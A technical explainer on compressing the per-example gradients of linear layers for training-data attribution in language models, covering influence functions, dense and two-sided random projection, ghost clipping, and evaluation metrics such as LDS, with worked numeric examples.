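# Compressing the per-example gradients of linear layers by projecting each side separately

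## Per-example gradients of linear layers and why they are compressed

Training-data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output of a trained model. Engineers use the estimates to find mislabelled or contaminated data and to pick examples for fine-tuning. Safety researchers use them to trace bad behaviour to the documents that contributed to it, and some people would like to pay data providers according to them. Most methods that are practical for language models compare gradients. Each training example has its own gradient, with one entry for every weight in the model, so much of the practical work in the field goes into making gradients smaller. Most of a language model's weights belong to linear layers, whose gradients have a simple structure that allows them to be compressed with much less computation than their size suggests.

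In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for pretraining sequences that, if added to the training data, would make a 52-billion-parameter language model more likely to complete the prompt "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". One sequence they found is a passage about Washington's Thanksgiving proclamation of 1789. The prompt and completion together form the query. An attribution method scores every training example for that query and sorts the examples by score.

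The direct way to get such a score is to leave one example out, retrain the model and see how the output changes. This is impractical for a large model and unreliable even for a small one, because random initialisation and data order make two runs on identical data differ. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines the true effect of a removal as an average over that randomness, which requires retraining many times per example. Gradient methods try to predict the result from a single trained model.

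### From one training step to a score

The per-example gradient is the gradient of the loss on one training example with respect to the weights. When the example is a question with an answer, the loss often covers only the answer. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses this loss, so each gradient is the update that the example would contribute during instruction tuning.

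When a model takes one plain gradient-descent step on a training example, its weights move by −η·g_train, where g_train is the example's gradient and η is the step size. To first order, the loss on the query changes by −η times the dot product of g_query and g_train, so the step lowers the query's loss if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. The simplest score is this dot product at one checkpoint saved during training. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up the dot products over several checkpoints, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. In a digit classifier with 240,000 weights, the first-order estimate of the loss change at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

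It leaves out the rest of the training data, though. A step that helps the query may also raise the loss on thousands of other examples, and further training would then undo it. The influence function, an old tool of robust statistics, accounts for this by estimating where training would have ended had the example counted for slightly more. Give the example a small extra weight ε. At the new optimum the total gradient must again be zero, so the displacement of the weights, Δθ, satisfies H·Δθ + ε·g_train = 0, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Solving for Δθ and multiplying by g_query gives a change of −ε·g_queryᵀH⁻¹g_train in the query's loss. Dropping the −ε and adding a damping term leaves the usual score:

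g_queryᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ g_train

Here g_train is the push that the example exerts on the weights. H describes how strongly the rest of the data resists movement in each direction, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push where the loss curves steeply and stretches it where the loss is nearly flat. The product with g_query turns the resulting movement into a change in the query's loss. (Papers differ on the sign. With this one, high scores mean helpful examples.)

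The damping λ is needed because H usually has no usable inverse. A network with more weights than it needs has directions in which the loss doesn't curve. Large models also aren't trained all the way to an optimum, so some directions can have negative curvature. Grosse and colleagues replace H with a Gauss-Newton approximation, which has no negative curvature, and add λ to its diagonal. They set λ for each layer to a tenth of the average eigenvalue.

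Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) show in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that damping also multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature μ by μ/(μ + λ). A direction with nine times as much curvature as λ keeps 90% of its contribution, and one with a ninth as much keeps 10%. Since damping already suppresses most of the flat directions, they argue that discarding directions entirely need not do much harm. This is a fair argument for keeping the high-curvature directions, but a weaker one for random projection, which keeps a random mixture of all directions.

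The theory behind the score also assumes a model at a unique optimum. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions have matched actual retraining poorly in neural networks, and they reinterpret the functions as describing a more local change around the trained weights. Researchers therefore can't judge a score by its derivation alone and rely on empirical tests.

### The gradient of a linear layer

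A linear layer computes y = Wx, where W has d_out rows and d_in columns. The output gradient δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. The weight W_ij affects only the output y_i, in proportion to x_j, so the derivative of the loss with respect to W_ij is δ_i·x_j. These derivatives form the outer product δxᵀ, a matrix with d_out·d_in entries. The d_out + d_in entries of δ and x determine the whole matrix.

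In a language model the same W acts on every token of a sequence, and the contributions add up. For a sequence of T tokens the layer's per-example gradient is

G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δ_T x_Tᵀ

The activation x_t already contains information from earlier tokens, and δ_t contains the effects on later ones, so Grosse and colleagues warn against reading the term for token t as the influence of that token.

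Take a layer with two outputs and three inputs, and a sequence of two tokens. Let x₁ = (1, 0, 2) and δ₁ = (1, −1) for the first token, and x₂ = (0, 3, 1) and δ₂ = (2, 1) for the second. Then:

```
   δ₁x₁ᵀ            δ₂x₂ᵀ            G
[  1  0  2 ]     [ 0  6  2 ]     [  1  6  4 ]
[ -1  0 -2 ]  +  [ 0  3  1 ]  =  [ -1  3 -1 ]
```

Attribution methods usually treat a gradient as one long vector, which means flattening G. Stacking its columns on top of each other gives (1, −1, 6, 3, 4, −1). The same vector comes out of the Kronecker product, written ⊗, which for two vectors replaces each entry of the left one with that entry times the whole of the right one:

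```
x₁ ⊗ δ₁  =  ( 1, -1,  0,  0,  2, -2 )
x₂ ⊗ δ₂  =  ( 0,  0,  6,  3,  2,  1 )
sum      =  ( 1, -1,  6,  3,  4, -1 )
```

So the flattened gradient is the sum over tokens of x_t ⊗ δ_t. This changes only the notation, but it simplifies the algebra of projections and curvature.

The dot product of two gradients can be computed without forming either matrix. Pruthi and colleagues point out that for two outer products, δxᵀ and δ′x′ᵀ, it equals (δ·δ′)(x·x′). Suppose the query has a single token with x′ = (1, 1, 0) and δ′ = (1, 0). The first training token contributes 1 × 1 and the second 2 × 3, for a total of 7. Multiplying G entry by entry with the query's gradient, whose top row is (1, 1, 0) and whose bottom row is zero, and adding the results also gives 1 + 6 = 7. Software can therefore store a gradient as vectors or as a full matrix without losing information, and the library *dattri-LLM*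 (2026) supports both forms, under the names "factorized" and "materialized".

### Too large to store, too slow to recompute

For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gradient of each training example contains 8 billion numbers, which take up 16 GB in half precision (two bytes per number). *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used a model of this size and a corpus of 365 million passages, for which full half-precision gradients would take up about 5.8 exabytes. Storage is also a problem for small models. GPT2-small has 124 million weights, and its gradients for a modest training set of 233,000 sequences would take up about 58 terabytes.

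The alternative is to store nothing and recompute the training gradients when a query arrives. This takes a forward and a backward pass over all the data, which is roughly as much compute as one epoch of training. Grosse and colleagues estimate that searching a whole pretraining corpus this way would cost millions of dollars per query. They reduce the cost per query by handling many queries in the same pass, but the next batch of queries needs a new pass. Choe and colleagues estimated that this approach, with the curvature approximation EK-FAC, would take 11,300 hours on an A100 GPU to run 256 queries against a billion training tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model. At the $4 an hour they quote, that is about $45,000 a batch, and a billion tokens is a tiny part of a modern pretraining corpus.

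The remaining option is to compute each training gradient once, compress it, and save it in a gradient store that is reused for all later queries. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on GPT2-small with 487 queries. Recomputing the gradients with EK-FAC took 20 hours, while scoring the same queries from a store of projected gradients took 211 seconds, though the store occupied 575 GiB. Gradients can be compressed much further. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses of safety in a model back to its training documents, represents each document with 64 numbers per layer.

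### Dense random projection

The standard way to shorten a long vector without knowing anything about it is to multiply it by a random matrix. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) flattens the gradient of the whole model and multiplies it by a matrix P of independent Gaussian random numbers, with k rows and one column per weight, to get a vector of k numbers. Pruthi and colleagues had described the same method for TracIn. If the entries of P have variance 1/k, the dot product of two projected gradients equals the true dot product on average, and it varies less around that value as k grows.

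The usual justification is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which *GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) states for a finite set of n vectors. With high probability, a suitable random projection to k dimensions preserves the distance between every pair of vectors up to a factor of 1 ± ε, provided that k is at least of the order of log(n)/ε². This bound doesn't depend on the original dimension, so a gradient with a billion entries needs no larger k than one with a million. The required k also grows only slowly with the number of examples, increasing by half when that number goes from a million to a billion.

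Attribution needs dot products, however, and the guarantee is looser for them. The error in a projected dot product scales with the lengths of the two vectors, not with the dot product itself. For two gradients of length one that are nearly orthogonal, a Gaussian projection to k dimensions adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1/√k. At k = 4,096 that is 0.016, which is larger than a true dot product of 0.01. Strong matches still stand out, but the noise may change the order of the many weak ones. Hu and colleagues add that the lemma doesn't fully cover the influence function, which places an inverse curvature matrix between the two gradients. Based on experiments, they still count dense projection among the strongest baselines.

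Projection also shrinks the curvature matrix to k by k, which makes it manageable to invert. But the software still has to form each example's full gradient before projecting it, so it must briefly hold 16 GB for each example in a batch. The projection matrix P is also large, with k times as many entries as the gradient it acts on. One of the larger layers of GPT2-small has 768 × 3,072 weights, and projecting its gradient to 4,096 numbers takes a matrix of 9.7 billion entries, about 39 GB in single precision. For a whole 8-billion-parameter model, Choe and colleagues estimate that the matrix would take 128 TB.

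The projection also requires a lot of arithmetic. It takes k multiplications for each entry of the gradient, whereas backpropagation takes only a few per token for each weight. With k at 4,096 and sequences of 512 tokens, compressing the gradient can easily take more arithmetic than computing it. Choe and colleagues report that TRAK ran out of memory on billion-parameter models, even on GPUs with 80 GB. TRAK's released code uses a structured random matrix, which avoids storing P and reduces the arithmetic but still needs the full gradient as input. Since the gradient is a sum of outer products, projecting the x_t and the δ_t separately before multiplying them could reduce both memory use and arithmetic.

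### Testing the scores

Compression is useful only if the scores remain accurate, so every method in this area comes with some test of accuracy. Three such tests are common.

The brittleness test removes the top-ranked examples for a query, retrains the model without them, usually with several random seeds, and measures how much the output changes. A larger change means the method found examples that mattered. The test covers only the top of the ranking. A variant counts how many examples must be removed before the prediction changes.

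The linear datamodeling score (LDS), introduced by Park and colleagues, covers the whole training set. They draw random subsets of the training data, train models on each, and predict the models' output for a query by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, averaged over queries. They use 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and train five models per subset, so one evaluation takes 500 training runs. Because each prediction is a sum, a single very inaccurate score can make it wrong, which isn't true of the brittleness test.

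Training five models per subset is meant to average out training noise, but five don't always suffice. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that the remaining noise pulls the score towards zero. For an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, the noise variance was 3.4 times the signal variance. By the paper's formula for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, even a perfect predictor would score only about 0.77 there with five models per subset. For GPT-2 on WikiText, the maximum is about 0.96. LDS values from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly, although comparisons within a benchmark are more reliable.

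The LDS is informative within one benchmark. On GPT2-small, Li and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.39 for EK-FAC with recomputed gradients, 0.31 for an influence function on projected gradients, and 0.06 for the plain dot product of gradients projected to the same size. In that experiment, leaving out the curvature lowered the LDS far more than compressing the gradients did.

Pretraining a large model 500 times is infeasible, but the tail-patch score of Chang and colleagues requires no retraining. They take one more training step from the final checkpoint on a retrieved example and measure how much the probability of the query's target text rises. They average this increase over the top ten examples for each query. Li and colleagues instead take a single step on all the retrieved examples together and tune the learning rate by hand, so the two groups' scores aren't comparable.

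The tail-patch score measures the effect of showing the model an example again at the end of training, which differs from the effect of never having shown it. Li and colleagues compared the score with LDS on GPT2-small and found that the two rose together nearly linearly across gradient-based methods, with similarity of internal representations as the outlier. They then relied on the score for models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, where the agreement is an assumption because LDS is infeasible to compute at that scale.

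## How sequence length decides between exact factors and the full gradient

Software can store a linear layer's per-example gradient either as the summed matrix G or as its exact factors, the T input activations and T output gradients from the backward pass. Which is smaller depends mostly on the sequence length T.

The factors take T(d_in + d_out) numbers. G takes d_in·d_out numbers however many tokens went into it. The two are equal at

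T* = d_in·d_out / (d_in + d_out)

T* is 2,048 tokens for a 4,096-by-4,096 layer and about 3,186 for a 4,096-by-14,336 layer, a common shape in models with about 8 billion parameters. It always lies between half the smaller dimension and the full smaller dimension, so narrow layers reach it at shorter sequence lengths. In GPT2-small, T* is 384 tokens for a 768-by-768 layer and 614 for a 768-by-3,072 feed-forward layer. Li and colleagues cut their GPT2-small training text into sequences of 512 tokens, so the factors are larger than the gradient for the square layers but smaller for the feed-forward layers.

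An input that is a single vector, such as an image fed to a simple classifier, has T = 1. For a 4,096-wide square layer, the factors then take 8,192 numbers and the full gradient G takes 16.8 million, so the factors are the clear choice. Each additional token adds another 8,192 numbers to the factors, while G stays the same size. At 512 tokens the factors are four times smaller than G, at 2,048 they are the same size, and at 8,192 they are four times larger. Advice that holds for single vectors can therefore be wrong for a transformer with a long context.

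### Inner products from the factors

The shortcut for two single outer products, (δ·δ′)(x·x′), extends to a pair of whole sequences. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of tokens:

⟨G, G′⟩ = Σ_t Σ_s (x_t·x′_s)(δ_t·δ′_s)

Here t runs over the tokens of the training example and s over the tokens of the query. In practice the software computes two tables, each with one row per training token and one column per query token. One table holds the dot products of the activations, and the other holds the dot products of the output gradients. Multiplying the tables entry by entry and summing the products gives the exact inner product.

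When both examples have T tokens, filling the tables takes T²(d_in + d_out) multiplications, or about 2.1 billion at T = 512 and d_in = d_out = 4,096. Forming both full gradients takes 2T·d_in·d_out, or about 17 billion, and their dot product adds another 17 million. For one pair of examples, the factors therefore need less arithmetic when the sequences are shorter than 2T*, which is 4,096 tokens for this layer.

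When the same training example is scored against many queries, the tables have to be computed afresh for every pair, at 2.1 billion multiplications each time. Comparing two full gradients that have already been formed takes only 17 million. Forming one training gradient takes 8.6 billion, about as many as four pairings from factors, so the full gradient requires less computation from roughly the fifth query onwards. This count leaves out the work of forming the query gradients, which is spread over the whole training set. The saving is a reason to sum over tokens in a gradient store that serves many queries, even at lengths where the factors would take less disk space.

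### Gradient norms and private training

The trick is older than its use in attribution. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) used it to compute the norm (the length) of each example's gradient in a batch, which most software at the time couldn't provide. One intended use was importance sampling, where training draws examples with large gradients more often. For single-vector inputs, the norm of δxᵀ is the norm of δ times the norm of x.

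Differentially private training also needs these norms. To limit how much any one example can affect the model, it clips each example's gradient to a maximum norm and then adds noise. Lee and Kifer applied Goodfellow's trick to clipping in *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020). Once the norms are known, weighting each example's loss by its clipping factor and running a second backward pass yields the sum of the clipped gradients directly. Their procedure still formed per-example gradients, but only for one layer at a time.

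*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) removed that step for sequences with a method called "ghost clipping", which computes the squared norm of G as the double sum above, pairing the example with itself. In the paper's tests, ghost clipping was three times as memory-efficient as Opacus, a library that forms the gradients. It could also train GPT-2-large on a 24 GB GPU, where Opacus couldn't fit one example at a time.

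Ghost clipping has its own length limit because its two T-by-T tables take 2T² numbers per example. They save memory only while 2T² is less than d_in·d_out, or up to about 2,900 tokens for a 4,096-wide square layer. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) applies this test to each layer separately and picks whichever method needs less memory. The limit matters most for convolutional networks, because a convolution treats every position in an image much as a linear layer treats a token. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022) calculates that in the first layer of the image classifier VGG-11, 2T² is about 5 billion, while the layer has about 1,700 weights. On the image model ResNet18, ghost clipping took more than 40 GB for a batch of 32, while Opacus took 2.5 GB.

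The count of multiplications also changes when the gradients come from a training run, because an ordinary backward pass already multiplies every δ_t by its x_t to compute the batch sum that updates the weights. In *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) sum these products over each example's tokens first, which briefly forms each example's G, and then sum over examples. The extra arithmetic for the norms then doesn't depend on sequence length. By their estimate, this takes fewer operations than the token-pair method except for very short sequences in small models.

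It adds memory traffic instead. At a context of 4,096 tokens and 10 billion parameters, the two methods move about the same amount of data, and with shorter contexts in larger models, using the factors moves less. So the 17 billion multiplications above are a fair estimate of the extra computation in a separate attribution pass that would otherwise stop at the factors, but during training most of them are not extra.

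All of this treats the layers separately and adds up their contributions. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) identifies this as an assumption of ghost clipping. The assumption fails when a model uses the same weight matrix for its input embedding and its output layer. The gradient of the shared matrix is the sum of two contributions, so its squared norm contains a cross term that a layer-by-layer total leaves out. Layer-by-layer totals of gradient dot products also leave out cross terms.

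### In-Run Data Shapley

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) turned ghost clipping into an attribution method. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a total among players according to what each one adds, on average, to groups of the others. In In-Run Data Shapley, the players are the examples in a training batch, and the total is the change in the query's loss over one training step. To first order, the examples' effects add up, so an example's Shapley value is, up to sign, the learning rate times the dot product of its gradient with the query's. The example's score is the sum of these values over every step that used it. This is also the idealised form of TracIn, which uses every training step instead of a few checkpoints. On GPT-2, the first-order estimate of a step's loss change was generally within 10% of the actual change.

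The query goes into the batch alongside the training examples. One backward pass then produces the activations and output gradients for all of them, and the double sum gives the dot products. For the weight update, the software reuses the same output gradients but leaves out the query. In experiments with GPT2-small on sequences of 1,024 tokens, computing these dot products barely increased training time.

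*Data Shapley in One Training Run* allows either order of multiplication for sequences, depending on memory. For a sequence of T tokens, two token-pair tables are smaller than two gradient matrices when T² is less than d_in·d_out. At 1,024 tokens, the matrices are smaller for GPT2-small's 768-by-768 layers, and the tables are smaller for its 768-by-3,072 layers.

The researchers scored about 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, against its validation set, then removed everything with a negative score and retrained. The new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Filtering with an influence function also helped, but slightly less. This is decent evidence that the scores can find bad data in bulk, but it doesn't test whether the top few examples for a single query are the right ones.

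The method also requires its queries before training starts, because it discards the factors after every step. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but the model was trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's update. The paper treats plain gradient descent as a stand-in for AdamW and leaves the extension to future work.

### Projection moves the break-even to a few dozen tokens

A two-sided projection multiplies every x_t by one small matrix and every δ_t by another. This shortens the vectors but leaves their number unchanged, so summing over tokens starts to save space at much shorter sequence lengths. With 64 dimensions per side, the projected factors take 128T numbers and the summed matrix takes 64 × 64 = 4,096. The two are the same size at 32 tokens, and at 1,024 tokens the factors are 32 times larger. In general, with r dimensions per side, the break-even length is r/2 tokens,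 so it falls as the projection gets stronger.

Summing the projected outer products also adds no further error to the scores; it loses only the breakdown by token. Projection is linear, so the sum is exactly the projection of G, and every gradient dot product is the same as the one computed from the projected factors.

*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) records gradients this way during fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. It projects both factors, multiplies them and sums over tokens during the backward pass. With eight dimensions per side and sequences of 128 tokens, this leaves 64 numbers per layer, whereas the projected factors would take 2,048. Recording the gradients together with curvature statistics added 2.6% to the training time on the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B and 11.3% on Pythia-6.9B. The larger run also used a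 different number format, so the two figures don't show how the overhead grows with model size.

### Data value embedding

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, also record gradients during training, but they use them to estimate how the final model would differ if one particular training step had left out one example, with the order of all the other data unchanged. An influence function computed at the final weights can't estimate this, because it gives two identical documents the same score even if one appeared at the start of training and the other at the end.

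Leaving out example z at step k changes the weights by η_k·g, where g is the gradient of z at that step and η_k is the learning rate. Every later step j then multiplies this displacement by (I − η_jH_j), where H_j is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. After the last step, n, the displacement is approximately

e(z) = (I − η_nH_n) … (I − η_{k+1}H_{k+1}) · η_k g

The vector e(z) is the example's data value embedding. Its dot product with the query's gradient at the final weights estimates how much omitting the example would have raised the query's loss. Because e(z) doesn't depend on the query, queries can be chosen after training, which isn't possible with In-Run Data Shapley.

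The method computes the embeddings backwards from the last step. It replaces each H_j with the sum of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the examples in the batch, so an example's embedding is its own scaled gradient minus a mixture of later examples' embeddings, weighted by how similar their gradients are to its own. A document about quantum computing therefore loses influence if many similar documents follow it. One running matrix per layer summarises the later examples, so the software doesn't have to compare all pairs.

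During training, the method stores the projected activations and output gradients. For sequences, as Li and colleagues point out, these factors keep the token dimension. The method's appendix recommends storing full gradients instead when T² exceeds d_in·d_out. That test is meant for the token-pair tables of an inner product, and as a storage rule it keeps the factors at sequence lengths where the full gradient is smaller. In a 4,096-wide square layer, it would keep them up to 4,096 tokens, although they stop being smaller than the full gradient at 2,048.

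The reported measurements come from Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile in sequences of 1,024 tokens, with a projection dimension of 1,024 per layer. The finished embeddings took 171 GB, compared with 170 GB in the same setting for LoGra, the two-sided projection method of Choe and colleagues. Both figures are for single vectors with no token dimension. If the 1,024 dimensions are split as 32 per side, the projected factors of one sequence would contain 65,536 numbers per layer, 64 times as many, and would take around 11 TB for the whole dataset. The storage comparison omits this increase, which would be by far the biggest drawback of keeping tokens separate.

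On one A100 GPU, data value embedding turned recorded gradients into embeddings at 668 examples per second, against 42 for LoGra. LoGra is slower partly because it has to recompute every training gradient at the final weights, whereas data value embedding uses gradients recorded during a training run that was needed anyway. Someone who only has a finished model can't get the full speedup. The appendix offers a fallback that uses saved checkpoints and assumes that only one update happened between each consecutive pair.

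To check accuracy, the researchers left out each of 100 examples in turn and retrained small digit classifiers with everything else held fixed. The estimates had a high rank correlation with the actual effects. For a small convolutional network, it was 0.82 when the example was left out of only the last of ten epochs and 0.68 when it was left out of all ten. For a plain feed-forward network, influence-function estimates had very little correlation with the actual effects. These experiments used images and unprojected gradients, so they support the formula for e(z) but not the compression of long text sequences.

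On Pythia-410M, the embeddings indicated that data from about the first 2,000 steps had a large influence on the final model, data from the long stretch after that had little, and influence rose again towards the end. The researchers tested this by selecting training data only before step 2,000 and after step 20,000, and the resulting model did almost as well as one trained with selection throughout. Like In-Run Data Shapley, the method assumes plain gradient descent but was applied to models trained with AdamW.

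### The rank of a sequence's gradient

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. Each of the T tokens contributes one outer product to the gradient G, so the rank of G is at most the smallest of T, d_in and d_out. For a single-vector input, the rank is 1. For 512 tokens in a 4,096-wide layer, it is at most 512, so G has far fewer degrees of freedom than its 16.8 million entries.

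A few outer products often account for much of the gradient matrix. If all activations in a sequence share a large common component x̄, its contributions add up to (δ₁ + … + δ_T)x̄ᵀ, which is one outer product no matter how many tokens there are. The same happens if the output gradients point in similar directions. If a few badly predicted tokens have much larger output gradients than the rest, those tokens dominate the sum. The strength of these effects in real models has to be measured.

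Li and colleagues measured it on 1,000 projected gradients from each of three language models. They computed how much of a gradient's energy, meaning the sum of its squared entries, the best approximations with one and with four outer products capture:

| Model | Layers | One outer product | Four outer products |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small (124M) | attention | 37.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT2-small (124M) | feed-forward | 30.2% | 49.3% |
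| OLMo-3-7B | attention | 38.8% | 63.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | feed-forward | 31.2% | 51.3% |
| Apertus-70B | attention | 74.3% | 93.8% |
| Apertus-70B | feed-forward | 55.0% | 77.1% |

The gradients are much more concentrated than a 100-by-100 matrix of independent random numbers, which would have about 4% of its energy in its largest component. Still, "low rank" describes the two smaller models' gradients only loosely, because a single outer product misses more than 60% of the energy, and four miss about half in the feed-forward layers. Apertus-70B's gradients are much more compressible, but Li and colleagues don't attribute this to size alone, because the models also differ in architecture, data and projected dimensions. The gradients were measured after projection, which limits their rank, so unprojected gradients may be less concentrated.

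Because of this concentration, one can keep a few outer products fitted to the sum instead of all T outer products or the full matrix. Li and colleagues do this for stored training gradients. Grosse and colleagues did it earlier for queries. They kept 32 outer products for each query gradient after applying the inverse curvature, so that more queries fit in memory during one pass over the training data.

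## Projecting the inputs and the output gradients separately

A two-sided projection shortens each token's input activations with a k_in × d_in matrix, P_in, and its output gradients with a k_out × d_out matrix, P_out. Both matrices are usually random. Taking the outer product of the two short vectors for each token and summing over the tokens gives k = k_in·k_out numbers per example for each layer. Forming the full gradient G, flattening it and multiplying it by the large matrix P_in ⊗ P_out would give exactly the same numbers.

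The Kronecker product of two matrices works as it does for vectors: each entry of the left matrix becomes that entry times the whole of the right one. P_in ⊗ P_out therefore has one row for every pair of a row p from P_in and a row q from P_out, and that row contains all the products p_j·q_i. The flattened gradient of a single token, x ⊗ δ, has the product x_j·δ_i in the matching position. The dot product of the two is

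Σ_j Σ_i p_j q_i x_j δ_i = (Σ_j p_j x_j)(Σ_i q_i δ_i) = (p·x)(q·δ)

The double sum splits in two because p_j and x_j depend only on j, while q_i and δ_i depend only on i. Repeating this for every pair of rows gives

(P_in ⊗ P_out)(x_t ⊗ δ_t) = P_in x_t ⊗ P_out δ_t

The left side multiplies a very long vector by an enormous matrix, and the right side needs only two small multiplications. Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so the projection of a sum over tokens is the sum of the projections:

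(P_in ⊗ P_out) · flattened G = Σ_t P_in x_t ⊗ P_out δ_t

The right side, written as a matrix instead of a vector, is Σ_t (P_out δ_t)(P_in x_t)ᵀ. Factoring out P_out on the left and P_inᵀ on the right gives P_out G P_inᵀ, so software that has the full gradient G can also get this result by multiplying G by a small matrix on each side. *dattri-LLM* uses the name "factor projection" for the version that starts from the activations and output gradients.

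### A worked example

The two-token example from earlier had x₁ = (1, 0, 2) and δ₁ = (1, −1) for the first token, and x₂ = (0, 3, 1) and δ₂ = (2, 1) for the second. Let P_in reduce the three inputs to two numbers and P_out reduce the two outputs to one:

```
P_in  = [ 1  1  1 ]        P_out = [ 1 -1 ]
        [ 1 -1  1 ]
```

Projecting each side first gives:

```
token 1:  P_in x₁ = (3,  3)    P_out δ₁ = 2    product = ( 6,  6)
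token 2:  P_in x₂ = (4, -2)    P_out δ₂ = 1    product = ( 4, -2)

sum     = (10,  4)
```

The other route starts from the full gradient G, whose rows are (1, 6, 4) and (−1, 3, −1). Multiplying by P_out subtracts the second row from the first, which gives (2, 3, 5). Multiplying that by P_inᵀ gives 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 and 2 − 3 + 5 = 4, the same two numbers.

Multiplying the flattened gradient (1, −1, 6, 3, 4, −1) by the large matrix P_in ⊗ P_out gives the same answer. The matrix's rows are (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1), and their dot products with the gradient are 10 and 4.

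Each number is the slope of the loss along one direction in weight space. The 10 is the slope along qpᵀ, where q is the row of P_out and p is the first row of P_in. A dense projection measures the slope along k unrelated random directions. A two-sided projection also measures k slopes, but each direction is a single outer product, and all k are built from the same few rows of P_in and P_out.

If the entries of P_in and P_out are independent, with mean zero and variances 1/k_in and 1/k_out, the dot product of two projected gradients equals the true dot product on average. Each pair of tokens contributes (P_in x·P_in x′)(P_out δ·P_out δ′) to the projected dot product. The two factors are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, (x·x′)(δ·δ′). Summing over all pairs of tokens gives the dot product of the full gradients.

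This doesn't bound the error in any one projection. The rows of P_in ⊗ P_out share random numbers, so a two-sided projection can be noisier than a dense one of the same size, and the usual guarantee for dense matrices doesn't automatically apply.

### From TracIn's appendix to LoGra

Pruthi and colleagues described the two-sided projection in 2020, in an appendix to the TracIn paper. They wanted to look up influential examples with a nearest-neighbour library, which stores one vector per example and quickly finds those most similar to a query vector. Storing the two projected sides separately would take less space, but the score would then be a product of two dot products, and they saw no way to search by that score quickly. Multiplying the sides together first gives a single vector of k numbers, so the score is an ordinary dot product.

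Their derivation covers a layer that receives one vector per example, so it has no sum over tokens. In their largest experiment, they used the outer-product structure on only the last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million images. They projected that layer's gradients to vectors of 1,472 numbers. Captum, an interpretability library, implements the fast score calculation from this appendix, also for the special case of a last fully connected layer.

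Four years later, Choe and colleagues applied the projection to language models under the name LoGra. They first released the paper in 2024 and published it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same name, in *LoGRA*, for an unrelated way of saving memory in reinforcement learning.

For a single token, LoGra's projection is the same as the one in the TracIn appendix, although Choe and colleagues present it as new. The extension to a whole sequence follows from linearity, and the formulas for the resources required are also the same. Chang and colleagues, who used a two-sided projection in 2024 to reduce the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model to 65,536 numbers per passage, credit the method to TracIn and describe LoGra as equivalent. LoGra's contribution is mainly practical. Choe and colleagues found a simple way to get projected gradients out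 of standard software, combined them with a curvature matrix, and measured the system on models with billions of parameters.

Later methods use the projection as a standard first step. Li and colleagues apply it and then compress the result further, and *Follow the Gradient* does the same with 32 dimensions per side.

### Running it with hooks

Deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch let users attach hooks to a layer, which are functions that run whenever data passes through it. A forward hook receives the layer's input activations, and a backward hook receives its output gradients. For one layer with 64 dimensions per side, the procedure is:

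```
draw P_in (64 × d_in) and P_out (64 × d_out) once, and save them
for each batch of training examples:
    forward pass:   u_t = P_in x_t      for every token
    backward pass:  v_t = P_out δ_t     for every token
    each example:   S = Σ_t v_t u_tᵀ    (a 64 × 64 matrix)
    write S and the example's identifier to disk
```

A query goes through the same steps with the same P_in and P_out. If either random matrix were different, the query's projected gradient would contain slopes along different directions from the stored gradients, and their dot product would be meaningless.

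This works for batches of any size because a language model processes each sequence in a batch independently. The output gradients that reach a hook are still separate for each example, and ordinary training combines the examples only afterwards, when it sums their weight gradients. Nautiyal compared gradients from hooks with those from backpropagating each example separately and found a cosine similarity of 1.000000 for every example in a batch.

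The two sets of gradients may still differ in scale, depending on whether the code sums or averages the loss over the batch. This changes the ranking only if the scaling factor varies between batches, which can happen when the code divides the loss by the number of tokens in each batch and that number differs. The example code of Choe and colleagues avoids the problem by summing the loss over tokens.

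Choe and colleagues released their software as LogIX. According to its documentation, a user adds a few lines of setup to an existing training script and wraps the forward and backward passes in one statement. *dattri-LLM* works in much the same way and can also wrap the whole call that starts a training run, even when the run splits the model across several GPUs.

Hooks can also record during training, which avoids a separate pass over the data. Nautiyal timed LogIX this way with random projections and found that it added 10.7% to fine-tuning time on Pythia-1B and 27.0% on Pythia-6.9B. Traceprop added 2.6% and 11.3% with the same kind of projection, which suggests that much of LogIX's overhead comes from its implementation rather than the projection itself.

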